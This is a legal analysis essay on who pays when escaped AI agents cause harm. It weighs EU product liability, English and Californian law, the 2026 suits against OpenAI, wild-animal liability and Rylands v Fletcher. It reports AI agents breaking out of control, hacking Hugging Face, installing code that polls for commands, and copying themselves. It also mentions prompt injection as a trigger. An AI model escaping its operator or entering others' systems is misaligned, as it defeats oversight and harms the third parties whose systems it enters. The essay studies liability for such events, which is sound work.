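- **Article 10** makes the court presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes, the court presumes causation. In technically complex cases a claimant who still faces excessive difficulty may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

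The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes that defence. This would be difficult to argue for a model released in 2027, because reports of escapes have been published. The presumptions do not help a victim who cannot tell whose agent did the damage.

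If the agent had wiped a home computer in Lyon instead of the clinic's server, the computer's owner could claim against the developer for lost family photographs and other private data, provided that restoring them cost money. She would not have to prove carelessness, and she could ask for the developer's test records.

The clinic would get nothing if it were a company, because only natural persons can claim. A doctor who owned the clinic alone and practised under her own name would be a natural person, but the directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also excludes data used professionally, even if the data is also used privately. A patient could claim if the missing records led to a treatment error that injured him. Hugging Face's claim would fail on all of these grounds, and also because the directive compensates for the destruction or corruption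 of data, not for its theft.

A manufacturer is also not liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service, and a developer that tests an agent only on its own machines in California has probably done neither in the EU. Business victims can still sue under national law, usually by proving fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, for companies as well as individuals, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

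### English law and the UKJT statement

English law leaves a similar gap. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final legal statement of July 2026, an operator may have to pay for harm its AI causes by itself if the operator was careless. Otherwise the victim bears the loss, unless a contract provides differently.

English statutes do little to change this result. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime but gives victims no express right to sue. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes product liability without proof of fault, but it covers goods, and it covers property damage only if the property is of a kind ordinarily meant for private use. The taskforce thinks the Act can cover an AI built into a machine, but even then the clinic would have no claim under it for its server.

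The law is also unsettled on whether deleting records counts as property damage. In R v Whiteley (1991), a criminal case, the Court of Appeal held that a hacker who altered files had damaged the disks that stored them, because he had rearranged their magnetic particles. The clinic would cite this case, and the company would respond with Your Response v Datateam (2014), in which the same court held that a database is not tangible property that anyone can possess. The cases are compatible, since a disk can be damaged property even if the database on it is not, and on that reasoning the clinic has a fair chance of showing property damage.

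### The suits against OpenAI

LASST sued in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, citing the breach of section 502 as the unlawful business practice. The route is indirect because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. To meet this requirement, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance.

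LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. It does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The case had barely begun in early October.

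Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraud and public nuisance, as well as two titled "strict liability", one for defective design and one for failure to warn. Both strict liability counts are product liability claims about what ChatGPT allegedly does to its users, such as encouraging self-harm, and do not involve escaped agents.

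Florida added the escapes to its case against OpenAI on 28 September, when it asked for a temporary injunction. The orders it sought include a ban on developing new models without safeguards and approval from independent third parties, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). The state argues that it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted standards that apply to the whole industry. The company had moved the case to federal court in July, but Florida filed its September motion in state court, so the case had apparently returned there. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November.

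California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. This is the first state suit over the cyberattacks themselves. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of letting its agents enter other people's systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* says the state wants monetary damages. IBTimes UK gives a more detailed and legally precise list: injunctions, restoration of money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

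Those penalties could total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if the court counted each of the 80 admitted losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities. They could be far larger if it counted misleading statements to individual consumers. Either way, the money would go to public funds. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed.

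Four nonprofit groups filed a broader suit on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The groups make another unfair competition claim, based partly on interference with computer systems, and seek to stop the companies from developing new models, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they also invoke California's bar on the autonomy defence.

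Press accounts of the LASST, California and nonprofit complaints mention no strict-liability claim. Florida's complaint has two, but both are product-liability counts that require a defect. None of the four suits seeks compensation for the organisations whose systems the agents entered. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said his group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. The suits may change how OpenAI tests its models, but they are unlikely to establish what a careful operator owes to a business its agent harms.

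### What each claim leaves uncovered

| Claim | What the victim must prove | Losses left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and a recognised loss | All harm from careful operators; most purely financial loss |
| Trespass to goods | Deliberate interference with the victim's property and, in California, harm to the computer or its functioning | Accidental intrusions; data that an agent copied without impairing the system |
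| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | An intentional act by the defendant, and usually $5,000 of loss within a year | Break-ins that no person intended; harm from negligent software design |
| California Penal Code section 502 | That the defendant knowingly accessed the computer, or caused the access, without permission | Break-ins that the operator did not know about, unless courts count the agent's knowledge |
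| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a public right; for a private claimant, also a special injury | Isolated break-ins; most individual losses |
| American product liability | That the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused injury or property damage | Harm from agents that never left the developer; purely financial loss |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | All losses of companies; professional property and data; stolen data; probably in-house agents run outside the EU |

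## Liability for escaped wild animals

Common-law countries have long made the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable for the harm it does. If a tiger had escaped from a well-run zoo and wrecked the clinic's server room, the clinic could claim compensation without proving that the zoo was careless. The keeper of a domestic animal, such as a dog or horse, is usually strictly liable only if they knew that the animal was dangerous.

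Some writers would treat machines in a similar way. In a 2009 conference paper, *Robots as Animals*, Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu compared robots to animals for liability purposes. More recently, Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* compared releasing an agent "into the wild" to letting a wild animal loose, and proposed that the English statute on animals could serve as the model for a new law on AI agents. England would need a new law because the existing statute covers only animals. American judges developed their rules on animals case by case and could in principle extend them to AI agents, although none appears to have done so.

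### Wild and domestic animals

The older cases presume that wild animals are dangerous and domestic ones are harmless. Lord Justice Scott explained this rule of English law in the Court of Appeal's *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), which concerned a camel that bit a man's hand at a zoo. Anyone who keeps a wild animal therefore does so "at his peril". vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016) reports that a Missouri court took the same view in 1857, ruling that an owner whose wild animals escape and do harm must pay even if he was diligent in confining them. If the animal is domestic, the victim must prove scienter, meaning that the keeper knew of its dangerous tendency.

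Both rules remain in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow. Section 22 makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it causes. An animal is wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Section 23 imposes strict liability when the owner or possessor "knows or has reason to know" that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category and the harm results from those tendencies.

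In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the judge-made rules of strict liability. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. Section 6(2) defines a dangerous species as one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or whose damage is likely to be severe if it happens. Other animals come under section 2(2), which sets three conditions:

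- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
- That likelihood came from characteristics that are abnormal for the species, or that are normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew of those characteristics, or an employee in charge of the animal did.

Section 5 gives the keeper a defence if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. It also bars most claims by trespassers on the premises where the animal lives.

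The English definition of a dangerous species suits AI agents better than the American definition of a wild animal. An agent can delete files and steal passwords but rarely injures anyone, so most agents would not meet the American test in section 22, which requires that personal injury be likely. *Animals*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, explains that the English test refers to severe damage, which includes damage to property. A keeper is liable even if the harm is not of the kind that makes the species dangerous, for example if his elephant stumbles and breaks something.

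In the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), Lord Nicholls set out the policy arguments for and against strict liability. Someone who chooses to keep an animal that he knows to be dangerous in some circumstances should bear the risk. On the other hand, everyone has to accept the ordinary risks of common animals as part of "the normal give and take of life". Both arguments apply to AI agents. Only a few companies test agents that can break into well-defended networks, and they impose that risk on many outsiders, which favours strict liability. An office agent poses a more ordinary risk, like a neighbour's horse. If the clinic runs such agents too, it exposes the logistics company to much the same risk.

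### The circus elephants and the runaway horse

In Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus (1957), a circus was leading its Burmese elephants past a funfair booth when a small dog ran out and snapped at one of them. The elephant chased the dog, others followed, and they knocked down the booth, seriously injuring a woman who was on show there with her husband. CaseBriefsCo's *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* notes that no elephant directly attacked anyone, and that the couple's manager had brought in the dog against the circus's rules.

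The circus was still strictly liable. Casebriefs' *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd* states that the rule applies to a wild animal out of its owner's control "even if the animal is tame". Mr Justice Devlin also refused to let the circus shift the blame to the person who had brought the dog.

AI agents can be provoked in a similar way through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a web page that causes an agent reading it to misbehave. If such text had sent the logistics company's agent into the clinic's server, the company could argue in a negligence case that the attacker's intervening act broke the chain of causation. That argument would not be available under the approach in Behrens, and section 5 of the Animals Act contains no defence based on the act of a third party.

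The leading case on domestic animals is Mirvahedy. One night in August 1996, Andrew and Susan Henley's three horses broke through two fences in Devon and fled about a mile to a main road, where one collided with Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. Nobody found out what had frightened the horses. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports that the trial judge found the Henleys had not been negligent about their fencing, but the House of Lords held them strictly liable by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that horses do not normally crash through fences but do so when badly frightened, that this was a characteristic found only "in particular circumstances", and that the Henleys knew of it.

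The decision helps victims of AI agents because it covers an animal that is harmless until something sets it off. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that may have included impossible tasks. If agents tend to break rules when they cannot finish a job, that tendency resembles a horse's panic. American law is less favourable to victims because section 23 requires a tendency that is abnormal for the category, and horses normally bolt when frightened.

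Section 2(2) would nevertheless be a poor model for a new statute. In Turnbull v Warrener (2012), the Court of Appeal called its drafting "grotesque". Hansard (2008) records an MP's bill to narrow the section after Mirvahedy, but the wording has not changed. Courts still struggle with it. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes a fallen rider's claim, which failed after the judge had found only that the horse shied at something it saw or heard, or thought it did.

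### Category of model or individual record

If agents counted as wild animals, an individual agent's good record would be irrelevant. The judges in McQuaker relied on an 1890 decision about an elephant, in which Lord Justice Bowen wrote, "People must not be wiser than the experience of mankind." He meant that someone who keeps a tame member of a dangerous class of animals takes the risk. The logistics company could not avoid liability by showing that its agent had passed every safety test and completed a thousand jobs without trouble.

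The result would therefore depend on how the law drew the category. A category of all AI agents would be broad enough to include a program that books meeting rooms. A category for each model would be narrower, but the same model can run with or without internet access and safeguards. The Animals Act counts sub-species and varieties as species, and courts seem to treat breeds of dog as sub-species, so fine distinctions are possible. The most sensible category would probably depend on both the model's abilities and the tools and permissions its operator gives it. OpenAI's unreleased research model, running a hacking test with some safeguards off, would be an obvious candidate for the wild class. The logistics company's agent is a harder case because businesses commonly use agents like it.

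The court in McQuaker drew the line between wild and domestic animals badly. It held that camels are domestic because no camel lives wild anywhere in the world, but wild camels survive in the Gobi Desert. The same reasoning would make every AI agent domestic, because people make all of them. The Animals Act avoids this problem because its test is only whether a species is commonly domesticated in the British Islands.

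Ireland's Law Reform Commission points out in a 1970s working paper that whether a species counts as wild is a question of law, so a precedent settles it for later cases. That works for elephants because they do not change much, but within nine months, Claude Opus models went from rarely passing the replication tests to usually passing them. A ruling on one generation of agents could be out of date before the next case came to trial. Legislators could address this by having a regulator maintain a list of the agents covered, so that companies would also know in advance whether strict liability applied to them.

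If agents counted as domestic animals, the clinic would have to prove knowledge, and the individual agent's history would be of little use because a company can start a fresh instance, which may have no history, for every job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a related difficulty with punishing AI systems: a user can replace a punished instance with a new one, while punishing the whole model affects instances that did nothing wrong. Liability does not raise the same concern about innocent instances, because a person or company pays. Since a model's instances share the same weights, it makes sense to judge the model as a whole and treat one instance's escape as evidence about all of them, at least when they run with similar tools and safeguards.

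Krook proposes making users strictly liable if they knew their agent was dangerous, for example because it lacked safeguards. His doubt about this rule is that if misbehaviour is "random and sporadic", a user whose agent has never caused trouble would not know it was dangerous and so would not be liable.

English cases partly answer this objection. The textbook chapter describes a rider who won her claim over a rearing horse even though that horse had no record of rearing. A keeper's knowledge that animals of the species behave that way in certain circumstances can be enough. By the same reasoning, a company that had read about agents breaking out during difficult tasks could have the necessary knowledge before its own agent broke out. An employee's knowledge also counts if the employee is in charge of the animal, so the logistics company could not claim ignorance of something its analyst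 knew. But a cattle owner was not liable for a cow that had become agitated after separation from her calf, because there was no evidence that cows in general react so strongly. The first victims of a new kind of AI failure would face the same obstacle, because there would be no evidence that agents in general fail that way.

The claim would also fail if the misbehaviour were truly random. If every agent has a small chance of going wrong and no circumstance triggers it, the tendency is not abnormal for the category. Sections 2(2) and 23 would then not apply, but section 2(1) would, because it has no knowledge requirement. Lord Nicholls said in Mirvahedy that the keeper of a dangerous species is liable even if he does not realise that the animal is dangerous. Krook adds a knowledge requirement for dangerous species that the Act does not contain. Krook's doubt is therefore a good reason not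 to treat powerful agents as domestic animals, but it does not undermine the wild-animal rule.

### Who is the keeper?

Under section 6(3) of the Animals Act, a keeper is anyone who owns the animal or has it in his possession. One animal can have several keepers. The Law Reform Commission concluded that the older common law based liability more on possession than on ownership. It cites an 1876 case in which a trainer was liable for a horse he knew was prone to bite, because he had control of it.

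Krook suggests that the user is the keeper of an AI agent. The analyst would then be the keeper in the clinic's case, but the analyst typed a lawful request and probably could not pay $200,000. The logistics company is a better candidate because it chose the agent's permissions and could switch it off. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer also has a form of possession, and it probably still owns the model. A statute could make both companies keepers and let separate rules determine how they divide the bill.

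The owner of a machine on which a stray agent runs should not count as the agent's keeper. DWF's *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024) reports that a woman whose horse kicked her in the face in a paddock sued the landowners, saying their tractor had frightened her horses. A court struck out her claim under the Animals Act because the landowners were not keepers, and she appealed. On the same reasoning, the clinic would not become the keeper of a copy that installed itself on its server. If the clinic were the keeper, it might have to compensate the copy's next victim.

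The animal rules also fit agents that never leave their operator's machines. The Law Reform Commission explains that an animal escapes under these rules when it breaks away from its keeper's control, whereas the separate rule for dangerous things on land requires them to leave the land. An agent that attacks the clinic from the logistics company's own servers has escaped in the animal-law sense.

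### Liability after the escape

Under section 6(3), a person who ceases to own or possess an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one, so he cannot argue that he stopped being the keeper when the animal ran away. The Scottish provision, *Meaning of a keeper of an animal*, expressly applies this rule to escaped and abandoned animals. The English wording appears to have the same effect.

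Suppose the agent leaves a complete copy of itself on the clinic's server and the logistics company then deletes the original. Under a version of section 6(3) written for agents, the company would remain liable for any damage the copy caused the following month. The clinic's technicians could isolate the copy without becoming liable themselves, because section 6(4) protects people who take possession of an animal only to prevent damage or return it to its owner. Section 7 of the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, a licensing statute, has a broader exemption that also covers people who have an animal for veterinary treatment or to transport it for someone else. A law on agents would need similar exemptions for security researchers who study captured copies and for network companies that carry them unknowingly.

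Suppose a stranger finds the copy, moves it to his own computer and uses it to send fraudulent emails. He has taken possession, so he becomes its keeper. The logistics company possessed the agent but never owned it, so it would remain liable for the earlier damage but not for the fraud. This rule is reasonable for a tiger, because the new keeper has it in a cage and can control it. It is less satisfactory for an agent, because the stranger may be anonymous or penniless and may lose control of the copy as easily as the company did.

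The developer's position would depend on who owns an escaped copy. An owner is a keeper even when someone else has the animal, so if the developer owned every copy of its model, it would share liability for the stranger's fraud indefinitely. If it lost ownership when the copy escaped, it would stop being a keeper as soon as the stranger took control of the copy. A better rule would hold earlier keepers liable for harm the copy did on its own initiative, but not for harm the stranger ordered.

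American law is more lenient to keepers in one respect. Wild animals that regain their natural liberty can cease to be anyone's property. In Mullett v. Bradley (1898), a New York court applied this rule to an escaped sea lion that a fisherman later caught. Under a related exception in the Second Restatement (1977), the possessor of a wild animal native to the area was no longer strictly liable once it had escaped and returned to its natural state. Section 22 of the current Restatement has no such exception, but it applies to an "owner or possessor", and a defendant could argue that he is no longer either.

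The exception makes sense for a fox, because one more fox adds little to the danger that local foxes already pose. A copy on the clinic's server is more like a tiger loose in Ohio, because there is no natural population of AI agents for it to rejoin. If self-spreading agents became common, a company could claim that its agent had merely joined thousands of others, a defense the English rule does not allow. The company would then owe less because so many other companies had also lost control of their agents.

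### Copying, design and instructions

A law copied too literally from section 6(3) would not cover most of the damage done by an agent that replicates. The section keeps a person liable for an animal he once kept, but if his tigress escapes and has cubs in the woods, he never kept the cubs. The logistics company could say the same about copies its agent made after escaping, and might even say that the copy on the clinic's server, not the original, deleted the patient records. The statute would have to make the keeper of an agent also the keeper of every copy it makes without permission.

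Identical copies also cause problems of proof. The Law Reform Commission describes an Irish case in which beagles strayed after a hunt and killed a farmer's sheep. He could not sue the dogs' owners because he could not tell which dogs had done it, and the hunt's organisers were not liable because their relationship with the owners had ended by then. If all the copies come from one company's agent, the clinic does not need to know which of them deleted its files. If several companies run the same model, the clinic, like the farmer, cannot tell whom to sue.

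Another difference is that people design agents. A zoo can build a stronger cage but cannot make tigers safer, whereas a developer can retrain its model and pass the improvement on to every copy it controls. The elephants in Behrens remained legally wild despite their training, which did not change elephants in general. Training a model can change the whole category, so a developer that made its model much safer would have a fair case for moving it to the domestic class. This is an argument for reviewing the classification regularly, not an argument against strict liability, which would give developers a financial reason to make such improvements.

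Agents also follow instructions, whereas most animals that cause accidents are not acting on anyone's orders. Under existing law, a person who sets a dog on someone commits battery, and an operator who tells an agent to break into a server commits an intentional wrong. The clinic's case lies between an order and an accident, because the analyst gave a lawful instruction and the agent chose an unlawful way to carry it out. An employee who exceeds instructions is a closer comparison than a runaway horse, but the UKJT has rejected vicarious liability for agents because they cannot commit torts. The wild-animal rule avoids this difficulty because it makes a keeper liable for the harm a tiger does, even though the tiger cannot commit a tort either.

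## Rylands v Fletcher and dangerous things that escape from land

English law has another strict liability rule, from Rylands v Fletcher (1868), for dangerous things that escape from land. The rule's original wording could describe a runaway AI agent, but later judges tied it so closely to neighbouring land that most victims of escaped agents would probably lose a claim under it.

### The reservoir case

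Rylands owned a cotton mill and hired contractors to build a reservoir for it. The contractors found five old mine shafts under the site. Nobody knew that earlier miners had filled the shafts badly, or that the shafts connected with a coal mine Fletcher was working nearby. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close the mine.

Fletcher sued in negligence and lost, but won on appeal without proving that Rylands had been careless. In 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who, for his own purposes, collects on his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his peril. If it gets out, he must normally pay for the damage that naturally follows. Blackburn's examples were straying cattle, water from a reservoir, filth from a privy and fumes from an alkali works. The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but Lord Cairns confined the rule to a "non-natural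 use" of land.

The judges in *Rylands v Fletcher* had dam failures in mind. In the leading modern case, *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Hoffmann recalled in the House of Lords that a reservoir near Sheffield had burst in 1864 and killed about 250 people. The rule would not have helped those victims, because Parliament had authorised the reservoir. Later courts narrowed the rule further. Counsel in *Transco* could not find a reported case since the Second World War in which a claimant had won under it, and Lord Hoffmann concluded that all the intellectual effort spent on the rule had produced very little.

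The Law Lords kept the rule in Rylands v Fletcher but described it as a branch of private nuisance, the tort that protects one occupier's land from interference by another. American courts built a broader doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities from the same case.

### Accumulating something exceptionally dangerous

Rylands applies only if the defendant collected the dangerous thing on his land. In Transco, a water pipe serving 66 council flats broke without anyone being at fault. The leak washed away part of an embankment and left a gas main unsupported, and the gas company spent £93,681 on repairs. Lord Bingham held that the council had not accumulated water, because it had only arranged a supply for its residents.

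A developer that stores a model's weights and runs hundreds of agents on its own servers has accumulated something in a fuller sense. The logistics company may not have done so if it uses the model over the internet, because the weights are then in someone else's building and the company keeps little on its own land beyond a program that sends requests.

The thing must also be exceptionally dangerous. Lord Bingham asked whether the defendant recognised, or should have recognised by the standards of the time and place, an exceptionally high risk of harm if the thing got out, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". This favours victims, because a developer cannot defeat this part of the test by showing that its sandbox made escape unlikely. Things that qualified in earlier cases included chemicals for making munitions and 500,000 tons of mining waste on a steep hillside.

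OpenAI's research model plausibly belongs on that list, because the company had switched off some of the model's safeguards and was testing its ability to attack computers. David Hart KC, the barrister who analysed the Hugging Face attack for the UK Human Rights Blog, thinks an agent capable of conspiring with other rogue agents certainly meets Blackburn's description. The logistics company's agent is more like a domestic water supply, which can do expensive damage but was not dangerous enough, in Lord Bingham's view, for the rule to apply.

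### Escape from one occupier's land to another's

Read v Lyons (1947) defined escape. The government had drafted Mrs Read to inspect a munitions factory, and in August 1942 an exploding shell injured her there. She did not allege negligence. The House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing had escaped from the factory. Viscount Simon held that a thing escapes only when it moves from land the defendant occupies or controls to a place he does not occupy or control.

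Under Rylands, an agent escapes only if it leaves a place the defendant occupied or controlled and reaches somebody else's property. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox but stays on its developer's premises has not escaped in this sense.

Many AI companies rent their computers. Viscount Simon's definition does not require ownership, so a developer that leases a whole data centre and decides who enters it should count as an occupier. A customer that rents computing time controls what some of the machines do, but not the land. The cloud provider controls the land, but it can argue that it did not bring the agent there for its own purposes. Read strictly, the rule might give the victim no claim against either of them.

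The victim's best reply is probably Charing Cross Electricity Supply v Hydraulic Power (1914), which applied the rule to a high-pressure water main under a city street. The water company did not own the street, but it controlled the main. A company with its own locked rack of servers in someone else's building is in a similar position. The comparison is harder to extend to a virtual machine, which is a share of a computer and which the provider can move between buildings.

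Shared data centres create another difficulty. Lord Bingham said that no claim can arise if everything happens on a single occupier's land. Suppose the clinic and the logistics company used the same cloud provider, in the same building. The agent could wipe the clinic's records without leaving the provider's land, so the clinic might have no claim even though it lost the same files.

Lord Scott rejected the gas company's claim partly because the council owned the damaged embankment as well as the flats. He added that Mrs Read could not have claimed for damage to her car either if it had been in the factory car park. It makes little sense for compensation to depend on where a cloud provider stores a customer's files, which is a good reason not to apply the land rule to agents unchanged.

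### Commands, code and copies

A dangerous thing may stay on the land even when the harm it causes crosses the boundary. *Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a tyre business in Hereford with about 3,000 tyres. In February 2008 an electrical fault started a fire that spread to the tyres and destroyed Gore's premises next door. The trial judge found no negligence but held Stannard strictly liable.

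The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Building Law Monthly's *Spread of fire held not to trigger liability* gives three grounds: the tyres were not exceptionally dangerous, they had not escaped, and keeping them was not an extraordinary use of the land. The second ground matters most for AI agents. As the New Law Journal's *Nuisance* (2012) explains, the thing the defendant brought onto the land must itself escape, and the escape of a fire it started or fed is not enough.

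The effect of this reasoning depends on the grade of the escape. At grade 1, the agent runs on its operator's machines and only its commands reach the victim. The operator would compare the model with Stannard's tyres, which stayed where they were while the fire spread. The clinic could answer that Blackburn's rule covered fumes from an alkali works, although the works never moved, and that the agent's commands are comparable to those fumes.

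The clinic could also cite Miles v Forest Rock Granite (1918). According to Legal Service India, the company used explosives to blast rock that was already on its land, and fragments injured someone on the highway. The injured person won, although the rock flew out rather than the explosives. After Stannard, however, the operator probably has the better argument.

At grade 2, the agent leaves code on the victim's machine, as OpenAI's agents did when they installed a program that checked for new commands. The code has now crossed the boundary, but the operator can argue that the agents wrote it themselves and that nobody was storing it as a dangerous thing.

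A grade 3 escape fits the Rylands rule best, though nobody has yet confirmed one outside a laboratory. If the agent installs a complete copy of itself on the clinic's server, the weights that the developer was keeping are now on the clinic's premises. Copying leaves the original in place, whereas water that escapes a reservoir is gone, but this should not matter because the danger to the neighbour is the same.

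### Extraordinary use of land

Lord Cairns's phrase "non-natural use" caused confusion for more than a century. Transco in practice replaced it with the test of whether the defendant's use of the land was extraordinary and unusual for that place and time. The council's use of its land for a water pipe plainly did not meet that test.

Whether a use counts as ordinary can change as a technology spreads. Lord Walker gave the example of the internal combustion engine, which a court in 1919 regarded as a dangerous innovation. It is now considered a necessity. Office agents may already be ordinary, but testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards off is still unusual.

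Developers might reply that such tests protect the public by revealing dangers before a model's release. In Rickards v Lothian (1913), Lord Moulton excluded from the rule any use of land that was "proper for the general benefit of the community", which would have supported this argument. But Lord Bingham found the phrase unhelpful, and Lord Walker said that courts cannot sensibly weigh the general good against the risk to an individual. Both also doubted an earlier suggestion that making explosives could be an ordinary use of land in wartime, so a national security argument would probably fail too.

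Lord Hoffmann thought it useful to ask whether the claimant could reasonably have been expected to insure against the damage. That would count against a clinic that could have bought cover for cyberattacks. Lord Hobhouse objected that premiums cost money and that whoever creates and controls a risk should bear that cost. He argued that, by Lord Hoffmann's reasoning, careless drivers should not have to pay for damage because sensible people buy comprehensive car insurance. His objection is persuasive in the clinic's case because the clinic neither chose the risk nor controlled the agent.

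### Foreseeable harm, lost records and injured people

In Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather (1994), solvent spilled at a tannery had seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole. The House of Lords rejected the company's claim because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of harm. Under Rylands, the claimant must therefore show that the type of damage was foreseeable, but not that the escape was. Hart adds that the mechanism need not be foreseeable either.

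This way, the clinic would not have to argue about whether anyone could have foreseen the break-in. It would be enough that someone in the company's position could foresee that an agent with hacking skills might delete files if it escaped.

The nature of the loss is a more serious problem. In negligence, the clinic already has to argue that a wiped disk is damaged property. Even if it won that argument, its Rylands claim could still fail, because the rule protects only land and interests in land. In Hunter v Canary Wharf (1997), Lord Hoffmann accepted that an occupier whose land is flooded may also recover for movable goods and lost profits. But the clinic would first have to show some harm to its premises, and the agent did not damage the building. If the agent had instead turned off the heating in midwinter and the pipes had burst, the clinic could claim for the flooded rooms and probably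 for the cancelled appointments too.

The rule also does not cover personal injury. A few claimants recovered for injuries in the early twentieth century, but Lord Hoffmann thought Cambridge Water and Hunter had settled the point against such claims. A patient who received the wrong treatment because of the missing records would have to sue on some other basis.

Not all scholars who want strict liability for AI share these priorities. In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, Soyer and Tettenborn propose it for death and personal injury but would keep fault-based liability for harm to dignity or reputation. This would protect the injured patient, whom Rylands excludes.

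### Acts of strangers and other defences

An occupier is not liable under Rylands if a stranger caused the escape. In Rickards, someone maliciously blocked a washbasin on the top floor of a building and left the tap running. The water ruined stock on a floor below, but the occupier did not have to pay. Lord Hoffmann remarked in Transco that the rule is "not particularly strict" if it excludes escapes caused by vandals, since vandalism is one of the most common causes.

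For AI agents, the most likely strangers are attackers who plant instructions on web pages. Unlike the circus in Behrens, which could not blame the person who brought the dog, a company sued under Rylands could blame the attacker. It might still lose if it should have expected the attack. The case summary *Rylands does not apply to Statutory Works* describes Hale v Jennings (1938), in which a chair came off a fairground ride after a man had been fooling about on it. The owner was liable because he should have anticipated that kind of behaviour. Transco disapproved of Hale, which had allowed a claim for personal injury, but Hale's treatment of strangers still makes sense. Planted instructions are a well-known hazard for agents that browse the web, so an operator of such an agent should expect them.

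An operator cannot use the act-of-a-stranger defence by blaming the agent, because in law the agent is the thing that escaped, like the water from Rylands's reservoir. The operator also cannot blame a contractor it hired to contain the agent, since Rylands was liable even though contractors built the reservoir. If Anthropic faced a claim of this kind, it could not defend itself by blaming the outside firm that set up its tests.

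When Parliament authorises a dangerous activity, the defence of statutory authority usually leaves the operator liable only for negligence, unless the statute provides otherwise. If Britain began licensing AI laboratories to run dangerous tests, it could accidentally bar strict-liability claims. Any licensing law should therefore specify who pays for the harm an escape causes.

The defences for natural disasters and for the claimant's own fault matter less. Blackburn excused a defendant if the claimant had caused the escape. The clinic's weak password let the agent in but did not cause its escape from the logistics company's control, so the password might reduce the award but should not defeat the claim.

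The defendant bears the burden of proving a defence. Lord Walker thought this was a practical reason to keep the rule, because a claimant may face a powerful company. This would especially help a victim who has no access to the operator's logs.

### Whether English courts would adapt the rule

Hart asks whether judges might create a modified form of strict liability for escaped agents. He sees a case for it because outsiders cannot see how an AI model works, and a victim may be unable to prove what went wrong or whether anyone was careless. He also thinks OpenAI may not have been negligent in July if it could not reasonably have known about the software flaw that its agents exploited, just as Rylands did not know about the old mine workings.

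Hart nevertheless considers a new rule unlikely. Most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim, and he thinks trespass to goods may cover the rest. In Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia (2026), the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for putting spyware on a critic's phones. But that intrusion was deliberate, and Hart knows of no case about an unintentional intrusion into a database. Neither negligence nor trespass therefore clearly covers someone harmed by a careful operator's agent.

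The Law Lords' judgments provide a stronger reason for his prediction. In Cambridge Water, Lord Goff said that Parliament, rather than the courts, should generally impose strict liability for high-risk operations, because a statute can identify the activities it covers and let people know where they stand. Lord Bingham adopted this view in Transco. To extend Rylands to AI agents, a judge would have to remove the requirement of neighbouring land and redefine escape, and Lord Goff's remark is a good reason to leave those changes to Parliament.

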